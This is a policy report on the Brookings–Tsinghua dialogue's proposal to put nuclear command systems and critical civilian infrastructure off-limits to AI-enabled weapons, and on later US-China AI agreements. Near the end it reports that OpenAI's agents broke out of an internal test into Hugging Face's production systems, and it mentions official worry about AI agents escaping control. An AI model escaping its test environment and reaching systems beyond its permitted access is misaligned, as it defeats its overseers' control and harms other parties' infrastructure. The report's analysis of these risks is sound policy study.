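# Off-limits targets for AI-enabled weapons: the proposal from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

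## How the dialogue raised the question of off-limits targets, 2019 to 2025

Under the proposed off-limits pledge, the United States and China would promise never to aim AI-enabled weapons at nuclear command systems or critical civilian infrastructure. The parts of the pledge come from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, have run since 2019. Participants raised those parts separately, the earliest as a question, and no known document from the dialogue sets out the whole pledge.

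An AI-enabled weapon is a physical or cyber weapon that relies on AI for a function such as finding, choosing or striking a target. Examples include a drone that recognizes tanks in its camera feed and malicious software that uses an AI model to look for a way into a power company's network. Critical civilian infrastructure means the systems that civilian life depends on, such as power grids, water, hospitals, dams and air traffic control. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, links and sites through which leaders receive warnings and either order or withhold nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that writers often confuse NC3 with NC2, nuclear command and control, which in US doctrine means the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations.

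The participants also rely on two rules of the law of war. Distinction permits attacks only on military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

The dialogue is Track II, meaning that it consists of unofficial talks between experts and former officials and binds no government. R. David Edelman, a technology and security specialist at MIT who takes part on the American side, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability". He said officials seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one problem, but can later pick up some of the results or walk away. Statements from the dialogue are therefore good evidence of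 what some well-placed experts thought worth raising, but poor evidence of what either military would accept.

### The dialogue and its members

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, recounted its origins during a public discussion among participants, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Around 2018, after the program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, people in Washington and Beijing spoke of an AI arms race, yet the two countries communicated very little about it. The fear was that each side would arm because the other did, leading to a conflict neither wanted. The organizers chose a two-country format because, in Meserole's reading of history, norms against nuclear proliferation had also started between two powers and then spread. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, dated the dialogue's practical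 beginning to July 2019, when Brookings approached the Chinese side after a session on AI governance at a Tsinghua forum.

Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led the Chinese team. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings, led the American team. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, has summed up the purpose of the funding as "no harm to citizens", while Brookings stresses its independence.

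The first meeting took place in Beijing in October 2019. The second followed in Munich on February 14, 2020, with some of the Chinese scholars joining by video, according to CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020). The third moved online because of the pandemic, and CISS (2020) gives its dates as October 26 and 27, Beijing time. Between meetings the members worked in groups and exchanged written findings.

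Meserole thought that the early memos on how AI systems fail had the most effect. If one side believes that its rival does not understand those failures and will field unsafe systems, it has a reason to cut corners too. The memos showed each team that the other did understand. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the talks, including the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons. She wrote them so that nobody could tell whether the accident was American or Chinese. The first attempt at this method included a case that combined AI and nuclear use, and the participants were ready to discuss it, apparently to Schneider's surprise.

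The dialogue continued for much longer than the political climate might suggest. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, later took over the US delegation and counted 11 rounds by January 2025. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, counted 14 by June 2026. The teams also produced parallel glossaries of AI terms. Xiao Qian has conceded that tension between the two governments made progress difficult and limited it to some degree.

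### The essays of December 2020

Both teams kept their discussions confidential until December 17, 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) each published an essay in the Berggruen Institute's magazine *Noema* under the joint title *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The essays are the first public account of those discussions, and the phrase "off-limits" first appears in the dialogue's public record there.

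Allen gives four focus areas, each framed as questions. Under the first, off-limits targets, Allen asks, "Do AI-enabled weapons systems need new limitations restricting their use against specific targets?" and "Should there be any 'AI-free zones' or geographic restrictions on their use?" Allen does not define an AI-free zone, but it would presumably be a stretch of sea, land or airspace that such weapons must stay out of, whatever their target.

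The other focus areas are proportionality and human oversight, where the worry is unintended escalation; off-limits data; and the role the two countries should play in building international norms. Off-limits data bears directly on the question of targets. Allen asks whether countries should agree not to corrupt the training data of a rival's system to make it mistake civilian targets for military ones, or the reverse. A weapon trained on corrupted data could strike a hospital while its operators believed they were keeping a promise to spare hospitals.

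Fu describes the first item a little differently, writing that the teams discussed how to define the boundaries of "off-limits areas" for AI-enabled weapons. An "area" could be a place, a class of target or a field of activity, and she does not specify which. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, was more direct in a companion piece, *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. He wrote that future negotiations on norms would have to settle which data and targets are off-limits. He also wrote that the use of AI in nuclear command and control was a mounting concern. Neither Fu nor Allen mentions nuclear command, although the teams' scenarios already covered nuclear use or soon would.

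Many campaigners wanted a blanket ban on weapons that can identify and kill people on their own. Fu rejects this proposal as impractical because a global consensus would be hard to reach, negotiations would drag on, and at the current pace of development she considers militarization "all but inevitable". She thinks it more workable to require that AI-enabled weapons conform to existing international law, and to have countries cooperate on preventing the worst risks. She does not claim that a ban would be wrong in principle, so someone who thought a consensus was within reach would have little reason to accept her conclusion.

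Her case for having limits at all rests on three weaknesses of the technology:

- Technical defects may make it hard for an attacker to confine a strike, so that civilians suffer excessive harm and the conflict escalates. Fu doubts that existing AI can reliably tell military from civilian targets.
- Machine learning depends on large amounts of data, and biased or contaminated data can give commanders wrong recommendations. If another country has tampered with the data, a government might move its forces on the strength of false reconnaissance.
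- People and machines work together badly in some respects. AI does not reproduce human intuition or responsibility, and its decisions are hard to interpret, which adds to the danger in a crisis.

At about the same time, the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, was more hopeful on the first of these points. It held that a properly designed and tested weapon can comply with the law of war if a human commander or operator authorizes its use. The commission's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* explains that more accurate target recognition could reduce misidentification and so civilian casualties. Fu and the commission disagree partly because Fu was writing about the AI of 2020, while the commission was writing about weapons that have passed proper tests.

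The remedy on Allen's list also doesn't fully address Fu's worries. A rule about targets restrains a commander who might choose to hit a dam, but it does much less to stop a weapon from hitting the dam by mistake, and Fu mostly describes mistakes. Her own proposals address this problem better. She wants limits on the scope of damage, standards for data, respect for the initiative of human commanders, and (a Chinese suggestion) some grading of weapons by their degree of autonomy.

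The two teams jointly affirmed more general points, of which Allen reports three. First, the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with customary and international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality, and both developers and operators should be trained in that law and accountable for following it. Second, the weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Third, the talks should continue. Allen adds that these were the views of the participating experts and not necessarily those of their governments.

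Neither essay contains a list of off-limits targets or reports an agreement to draw one up. Allen had asked whether AI-enabled weapons needed new limits beyond the principle of distinction, which already protected civilian objects from every kind of weapon, so affirming existing law did not answer his question. The day after publication, CISS presented the project's preliminary results at a public session at Tsinghua (CISS 2020), where Fu called for an inclusive international committee to work out norms. Zheng's news report on the talks, *China-US relations*, also lists off-limits targets among the subjects covered and mentions no result.

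### From a question to a proposed pledge

Of the two kinds of target now in the pledge, nuclear command entered the discussion first, and experts were already studying it elsewhere. In April 2021, teams from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies issued a joint report on cyber threats and the stability of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), *关于中美建立网络-核指挥、控制与通信系统稳定性的报告* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). Lu Chuanying, a member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, co-wrote the report.

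That December, after five rounds of the dialogue, Zhu Rongsheng of CISS drew on its findings for a paper about the dangers of military AI, *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu 2021). Zhu warned that biased data may lead a system to give commanders bad advice, and that an AI-enabled cyberattack that damaged nuclear command and control would be even more dangerous. He urged states to show restraint in developing, deploying and using AI-enabled weapons and to establish "bottom lines" for military competition quickly. Much of his criticism was of Washington, for shifting AI from cyber defense toward cyber offense and for installing it on aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs. To establish the bottom lines, he relied on self-restraint and on educating the people who handle the weapons, and did not propose a promise for both sides to make.

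Infrastructure first appeared as a possible off-limits target in 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to open an official channel on AI, and Brookings scholars were suggesting topics for its agenda. One early set of suggestions, *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, recommends setting boundaries around military uses of AI and agreeing that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions, but it does not mention limits on targets.

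In April, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl 2024) went further. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, and Kahl suggested that officials examine "areas of mutual vulnerability", such as AI-enabled systems that may threaten critical infrastructure. They listed hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, electrical grids and air traffic control as exposed to cyberattacks that AI could make easier. They also mentioned AI that helps someone develop and release a dangerous pathogen.

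This is the closest any of these texts comes to a list of civilian targets, but Hass and Kahl offered it as a subject for talks, not as a list of targets to spare. They hoped the talks would yield confidence-building measures, which are non-binding steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lower the risk of misreading a rival. They also did not say whose attacks they meant. Their description covers a criminal gang that shuts down a hospital with AI-written malware as well as a foreign military, and no promise between two governments would bind the gang.

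The nuclear half appeared as a pledge in a later collection of essays by members of both delegations. One contributor cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, so the collection must have come out after that. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the lead essay. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, she divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis may begin with a technical failure or with a government's use of an AI-enabled platform, including to deliberately disrupt or destroy some function. Its effects may include damage to the infrastructure that supports civilian life. Sisson proposes ways to rank these dangers so that the two governments can decide what to regulate first, but she does not single out any target for protection.

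Kahl's reply ends a list of eight possible steps with an addition to the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear use. Both countries would promise not to use AI to "interfere with each other's" nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The leaders' statement concerns how each country runs its own arsenal, while Kahl's addition concerns what each may do to the other's. "Interfere" is also broader than "attack". It would cover jamming a warning radar or feeding it false signals, even if nothing broke, and an AI program could interfere without being a weapon in the ordinary sense. But the promise would cover only the two countries' systems, not those of Russia, India or any other state. Kahl presented the idea as an avenue to explore, and his essay acknowledges how hard compliance would be to check.

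Kahl co-wrote the passage on infrastructure and wrote the one on NC3, the two halves of the off-limits pledge, but he did not combine them in either text. The nuclear half exists as a one-sentence draft commitment, while the infrastructure half is still only a topic that two Americans thought governments should discuss.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, also replied to Sisson, and his essay contains the strongest language on the Chinese side. Sun wants the United States, China and other major technological powers to agree on "categories of AI military applications that are strictly off limits", and hopes these red lines will come to work like taboos. He names no categories, and his wording covers uses of AI rather than targets. A ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear missile, for example, would satisfy it without protecting any power stations. In the same collection, Xiao Qian uses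 "red lines" differently, to mean sensitive areas in which the two countries cannot cooperate, and which they should mark clearly so that they can work together on the rest.

Sun returned to the subject in the CISS report of June 2026, arguing that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic. He wrote that both countries should consider AI's possible benefits for nuclear systems as well as its risks, and that it is therefore crucial to find red lines both can accept. Xiao and colleagues published that argument as advice for the renewed official talks. These red lines would limit how a country uses AI in its own nuclear command, whereas Kahl's pledge concerns the use of AI against the other country's.

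## Why these two kinds of target, and what a pledge would have to define

Keeping AI-enabled weapons away from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is meant to prevent a nuclear war that neither side intended to start, while the main reason to keep them away from civilian infrastructure is to protect the people who depend on it. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other. Existing law already protects hospitals but not nuclear command posts.

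### The danger of striking nuclear command

A state planning a nuclear first strike would have good reason to blind its opponent's radars and cut its communications beforehand. So if a warning radar stops working during a crisis, the leaders who depend on it have to consider that missiles may follow. The cause could be a technical fault, or an attack meant only to help a conventional campaign, but in the first minutes they may have no way to tell.

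They must also ask whether they could still retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works only if enough weapons, and the means of ordering their use, would survive an attack. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the report by Xiao and colleagues, describes a "use it or lose it" dilemma for the weaker side once it doubts that its forces would survive. The stronger side may be tempted to disarm its rival. Damage to communications can raise the same doubt as damage to missiles, because a crew that never receives an order cannot retaliate.

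Leaders may have only minutes to work this out. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, before an incoming attack lands, and suspects China of moving toward the same posture, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The report also cites a retired officer of China's missile force who put the country's reaction time at "within a few minutes".

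AI adds to the danger partly by shortening the time between spotting a target and striking it. An attacker could therefore hit several radars and relay stations before the other side understood the first loss. Fear of such an attack may push the defender to automate more of its own warning and response.

AI systems also fail in ways their operators struggle to explain. In the same report as Qi, Xiao Qian warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Suppose a drone's software mistook a nuclear warning radar for an air-defense radar. The drone's owner might be unable to show that this was an error, and the radar's owner would have little reason to believe that it was.

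The defender's own AI can fail too. Su and colleagues point out that there have been few nuclear crises for a system to learn from. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. In September 2025 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. A year later, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the association's director, Kimball (2026), described a race among the American, Chinese and Russian militaries to do so.

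The effect on hidden forces may matter most in the long run. Submarines and mobile launchers survive because they are hard to find, and AI that sifts sonar recordings and satellite images could make them easier to find. Chinese experts fear this could happen to their mobile launchers, and Su and colleagues cite a 2024 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that argued for road-mobile American missiles because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines.

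An off-limits pledge would address only part of this. Searching for a submarine is reconnaissance, so a promise not to attack NC3 would not restrict it. Nor would the promise prevent errors in a defender's own warning software. Qi wants countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, to help keep the balance stable. Those promises would address the fear of a first strike more directly, if each side believed the other's.

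Two recent wars offer some evidence about the risk. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Kimball treats the strike as an AI-targeted attack on nuclear-related infrastructure, which is more than the evidence supports. The missiles hit an air base, and the SIPRI report relies on a Pakistani research center for the claim that they used AI for guidance and target recognition. Pakistan would have had the same amount of time to judge a BrahMos that didn't use AI.

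In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers, as Su and colleagues also report. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is evidence against any claim that such strikes lead quickly to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a nuclear first strike from it. If the United States did the same damage to China's forces, Beijing could not be so confident that no nuclear first strike was coming.

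### The danger to civilians

When a power grid fails, water pumps stop and hospitals switch to generators, often far from any fighting. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, said at the January 2025 Brookings event that AI could spare citizens by bringing the danger of war directly to the people who decide on it. The infrastructure half of the pledge fits that hope, but the nuclear half conflicts with it because it would protect the systems leaders use to give commands.

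Both countries also have a self-interested reason for restraint. Neither can fully defend its networks, so each might gain more from not being attacked than it would lose by not attacking. Each already accuses the other of attacking such systems. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, cites American allegations about China's "Typhoon" hacking campaigns and a Chinese charge that the US National Security Agency has attacked China's National Time Service Center since 2022.

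The bargain works only if both sides feel vulnerable. China Books Review's *Before parity*, a 2026 commentary, proposes that Washington reaffirm red lines against Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure and commit to the same restraint. It also argues that serious talks on control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable AI. The wait may be short, since Anthropic's founder expects Chinese and open-source developers to match the company's Mythos model within six to twelve months.

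An attack on infrastructure could also lead to nuclear use. Under the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, Washington would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as those on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear command and warning systems.

Some harm to civilians would come from error, and the dialogue's question about off-limits data is relevant to that harm. A targeting system learns from labeled examples, so someone who alters enough of the images or labels can teach it a false rule that may go unnoticed until the weapon is in use. Allen asked about corruption in both directions, and a state would have very different motives for each.

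A state has little reason to make its hospitals look like barracks to a rival's weapons, although a third party hoping to provoke a wider war might do so. The state has an obvious reason to make its missile launchers look like buses. The trick would protect the launchers at first, but once the rival discovered it, the rival would stop trusting its software to identify buses, and real buses would be in more danger. States that make a promise about targets therefore also need to make one about data.

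These dangers were more distant when the dialogue began. Allen wrote in 2020 that most AI-enabled weapons were "relatively immature" and not yet widely deployed. He thought this made it a good time to agree on limits, because militaries are less willing to give up a capability once they have paid for it and built plans around it. In June 2026, Qi wrote that AI was already widely integrated into both countries' weapons and support systems.

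Cyberattacks have changed as well. In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models to run an autonomous espionage campaign, according to China Books Review. An intruder who can copy files from a utility's network may also be well placed to damage it. By Allen's reasoning, the two countries now need limits more but would also give up more by accepting them.

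### What existing law already forbids

Much of what the proposal says about infrastructure repeats existing law. The main written rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. China has been a party since 1983. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, though it accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality as customary law.

Article 52 protects all civilian objects and sets a two-part test for military ones. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Article 54 protects drinking-water installations and other things civilians need to survive.

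Article 56 is stricter about dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. A party may not attack them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release floodwater or radiation and so cause severe losses among civilians. The exceptions are narrow. A nuclear power station, for instance, loses this protection if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The United States does not accept Article 56 as customary law. A pledge that named dams and nuclear power stations would therefore be a new commitment for the United States, while China would largely be repeating an old one.

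Those rules govern armed conflict. The nearest counterpart for peacetime cyberattacks is a voluntary norm that a UN group of government experts, including an American and a Chinese, adopted by consensus in 2015. Under the norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The norm does not list what counts as critical infrastructure. It also does not explicitly address planting malicious software for later use, which China Books Review calls "pre-positioning" and counts among the obstacles to trusting China. A promise never to "aim" AI-enabled weapons at a power grid might cover planted software, if the drafters said so.

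A nuclear command post or warning radar is normally a lawful military target, subject to the usual limits on harm to civilians nearby, so the pledge would forbid attacks that the law allows. It would also go further than the Cold War precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems, but the agreement did not forbid the interference.

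Jiang describes a long-standing American strategy, known as "left of launch", of disabling enemy missiles before they fire, including by cutting off their command systems through cyber operations. The new restraint would require Washington to give up the AI-enabled part of that strategy against China.

### Why forbid only AI-enabled attacks?

Under the pledge, a general could not send an AI-guided drone against a warning radar but could destroy the same radar with an ordinary missile. The escalation argument gives little support to that distinction, because the radar's owner would fear what may come next however the weapon was guided. The rule could even do harm if AI guidance helps weapons hit a transformer and miss the hospital beside it, because commanders may turn to less accurate ones. Dong Ting of CISS raised a related doubt at the Brookings event, saying that some supposed AI risks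 were familiar cybersecurity problems amplified by AI and asking which were fundamentally new.

The best reply is that AI could make such attacks cheaper, more frequent and less deliberate. A missile strike on a power station is an open act of war, and a government normally knows when it has ordered one. But AI agents could probe thousands of utilities at once in peacetime, and any of those intrusions might go wrong. A weapon that chooses its own targets could also hit a radar that no commander meant to attack. Forbidding these uses would remove some of the ways a war could start, even if others remained.

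There is some historical support for the reply. CNAS (2022), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses may be possible. One success it lists is the ban on permanently blinding lasers, which restricts one means of injury and leaves many others lawful. It also lists failures, including attempts to limit the bombing of cities, which are a less encouraging precedent for a rule about targets. Su and colleagues likewise expect states to resist bans on whole capabilities, and suggest rules about behavior instead. One of these, that states should not use uncrewed vehicles to target nuclear infrastructure, is close to the nuclear half of the pledge.

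The reply is convincing for AI-run cyberattacks and for weapons that choose their own targets, but much weaker for a missile that a person aims and AI only steers. For NC3, the reasons given for the pledge point toward a promise not to attack it by any means. Militaries would resist that broader promise more strongly, so the main attraction of a rule limited to AI-enabled weapons is that the two governments might accept it.

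A pledge would also have to specify whether it restricts AI as the means of attack or as the target. Jiang proposes that the two countries refrain from attacking each other's AI systems within NC3, including by data poisoning. Kahl's version would restrict AI as the means of interference. Jiang's rule would cover a hand-written virus that corrupted an AI warning system, and Kahl's would cover an AI-guided drone that hit a simple radio mast, but neither would cover both.

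### A substation that feeds a hospital and a command post

The dialogue's participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions. In September 2023 the two teams had 25 overlapping terms and planned a joint glossary, according to CISS (2023), but they published separate ones. They later turned to risk. They exchanged 20 terms in February 2025 and each defined nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Neither the American glossary, which the Brookings Institution (2024) still updates, nor the first Chinese one, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has an entry for "AI-enabled weapon", "critical infrastructure" or NC3.

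Suppose an electrical substation supplies a hospital and a military command post that relays orders to conventional and nuclear forces. Under the law of war, the substation may well be a military objective because of the command post, in which case the attacker must weigh the harm to the hospital's patients. The pledge is meant to give a firmer answer, but whether it does depends on how it defines three words.

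A pledge would have to define "target" to cover both the object struck and the function the attacker wants to stop. Suppose an attacker strikes a civilian substation to cut power to a nuclear command post. If only the object struck counts as the target, the nuclear half of the pledge does not apply, because a substation is not a command system. If only the function counts, the nuclear half does apply, but the attacker can deny having targeted anything civilian.

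The glossaries suggest where an off-limits list would enter the targeting process. In the American one, "target validation" includes checking that a target complies with the law of war and is "not otherwise restricted". In the Chinese one, the AI system carries out "target confirmation", which includes confirming that the target is lawful to attack. Software might therefore have to apply an off-limits list. However, in its entry on meaningful human control, CISS says that people should confirm critical steps such as target verification.

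If **"critical"** covers whole sectors, such as the electrical grids that Hass and Kahl mentioned in 2024, it protects every substation, including one that serves only a military base. If it depends on the consequences of an attack, a substation's protection may depend on whether the hospital it supplies has working generators. The nearest threshold in the American glossary is in its definition of catastrophic risk, and it is far too high to help. Such a risk would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. The Brookings Institution entry on dual-use technology, apparently the one added in January 2026, concerns goods with both civil and military applications, such as lasers and software. It does not cover how to treat a building that serves a hospital and an army at once.

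A pledge would have to define "AI-enabled". An attacker could use a drone that recognizes transformers by itself, a cruise missile that steers with AI, or an ordinary missile aimed at coordinates that AI software picked out of satellite images. The Chinese glossary entry for "intelligent weapons" is broad enough to include the first two and perhaps the third, since it covers equipment that supports combat. The American entry concerns unmanned systems, and the glossary excludes missiles from that category. China could therefore count an AI-guided cruise missile as an intelligent weapon when the United States does not. Neither entry mentions malicious software, so an AI agent that shut down a substation through its control network might not be covered by either.

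The Chinese side's proposal to grade weapons by autonomy, which Fu described in 2020, could help to draw this line. Its five levels are semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. A pledge that began at "highly automated" would probably cover the drone but not the missile with AI-chosen coordinates. But Fu's essay lists the levels without defining them. A semi-automated missile can also cut power to a nuclear command post as surely as a fully automated one, so the scale is better suited to deciding how much control a person should keep than what a weapon may hit.

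The drafters also cannot use China's category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon belongs to that category only if it has at least five characteristics, including that nobody can stop it once it is activated and that it kills regardless of the target. A drone that can be switched off would fall outside the category even if its operator sent it to attack a hospital.

The boundaries of NC3 are just as uncertain. Shanahan wrote for the Arms Control Association that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and that many non-nuclear networks feed into them. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition covers a wide range of infrastructure, while in China the term refers mainly to software and applications. Sun Chenghao, in his reply to Sisson, notes that satellite channels and many missiles serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and he considers separating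 the two technically to be impractical and possibly counterproductive. Jiang nonetheless wants the two countries to explore ways to distinguish dual-use parts of NC3 and spare those whose loss could cause a dangerous misunderstanding.

A broad definition of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would protect much of each side's conventional command network and give both sides a reason to route ordinary military orders through nuclear links. A narrow definition would require each side to tell its rival which links matter most. The two governments could avoid both problems by naming only things that cannot be hidden, such as large fixed warning radars, but that would leave most of NC3 unprotected.

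## What the two governments have agreed, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and to have people, not AI systems, make some military decisions. None of these agreements, as published or reported, puts a target off-limits. The closest to the pledge are two human control statements, one from 2024 on the use of nuclear weapons and one from 2026 on major military operations. The main public source for the 2026 statement is Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

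### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. According to the White House readout, they agreed to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. They made no pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones or out of the control of nuclear warheads, although the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, had reported a few days earlier that they would.

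The two governments opened talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024, on the risks and global governance of AI, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen, 2026), a summary from Chinese state television. Afterward, Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

Ryan Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" on Brookings' podcast. He said the diplomats had not done the preparatory work, so each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and goals. Hass was not in government at the time, but the two official summaries are consistent with his account. The Biden administration held no second round.

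At their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024, the two presidents nevertheless affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This is the firmest agreement in the record because both governments published it in nearly the same words.

The Lima statement is also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had already committed Washington to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly includes the warning data and analysis that reach a president before any decision. Under the Lima statement, a country could let AI software judge, without human review, whether a radar track was a missile, as long as a person gave the order to fire.

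### The talks resume under Trump

Xi and President Trump agreed to restart government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Hass expected the leaders to want some visible progress by their next meeting, in September, and urged both sides to settle an agenda beforehand. To Hass, the most pressing topics seemed to be AI's ability to amplify cyber threats and possible threats to critical infrastructure. These overlap with the infrastructure half of the off-limits pledge. But in the same conversation, David Edelman described the shared worry as one about criminals and terrorists getting these capabilities, and a government can share that worry while keeping its own plans to attack a rival's power grid.

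The first session was held in New York on September 20, during a round of trade talks. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), which reports a briefing by China's Commerce Ministry, says Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the discussion of AI. The ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism and said follow-up work would use the same mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also reports. Diplomats and national security staff had led the Geneva talks, whereas the officials who led this session negotiate tariffs and would not normally decide what a military may attack.

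According to the Phoenix Television commentator Lü Ningsi in *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”* (2026), the American side had asked for the discussion and for a system of alerts. Washington also made clear that its export controls on advanced chips were not part of the arrangement. Beijing confirmed little more than that a dialogue had taken place. Lü saw this as a familiar pattern, in which Washington advertises concrete results while Beijing stresses principles and avoids committing to details early.

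Bessent told CNBC that the two sides wanted protocols for the main dangers, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He listed these as non-state actors, including those active in cyberspace, and AI agents that escape control. The emphasis reflects an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent did not list attacks that one government orders against the other.

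Five days after the New York session, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for SI incidents. Super Intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI of all kinds. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term. But the next day China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. Apart from the name, they match almost word for word, though the White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026 and the State Council "in" November.

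The channel is a confidence-building measure, and commentators compared it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. It was also unclear whether the channel was operating yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood it was already running. More than a month later, Bessent still spoke of it as something the two countries were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of mid-November, no public statement had identified who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

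Expectations for the November dialogue were mostly about civilian safety. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account tied to Chinese state television, drew on conversations with people involved in the talks and proposed that the two sides define a "major risk", settle which incidents to report and how fast, and give other countries a voice. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on November 10, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. Neither agenda included limits on what AI-enabled weapons may attack.

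### Shenzhen and the weeks after

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they publicly disagreed, with Trump opposing global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety. Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

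The military understanding emerged the following day, when Bessent gave another interview to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, contains three versions of it from Bessent:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
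- The two countries accept that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved.

The three promises differ in scope and strength. The first would apply to a single drone choosing a single truck. The second and third apply only to "major" actions, a word Bessent did not define. The third restricts only the launch of an operation, not what AI may do once it is under way. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a person who glances at a screen and presses a key is involved.

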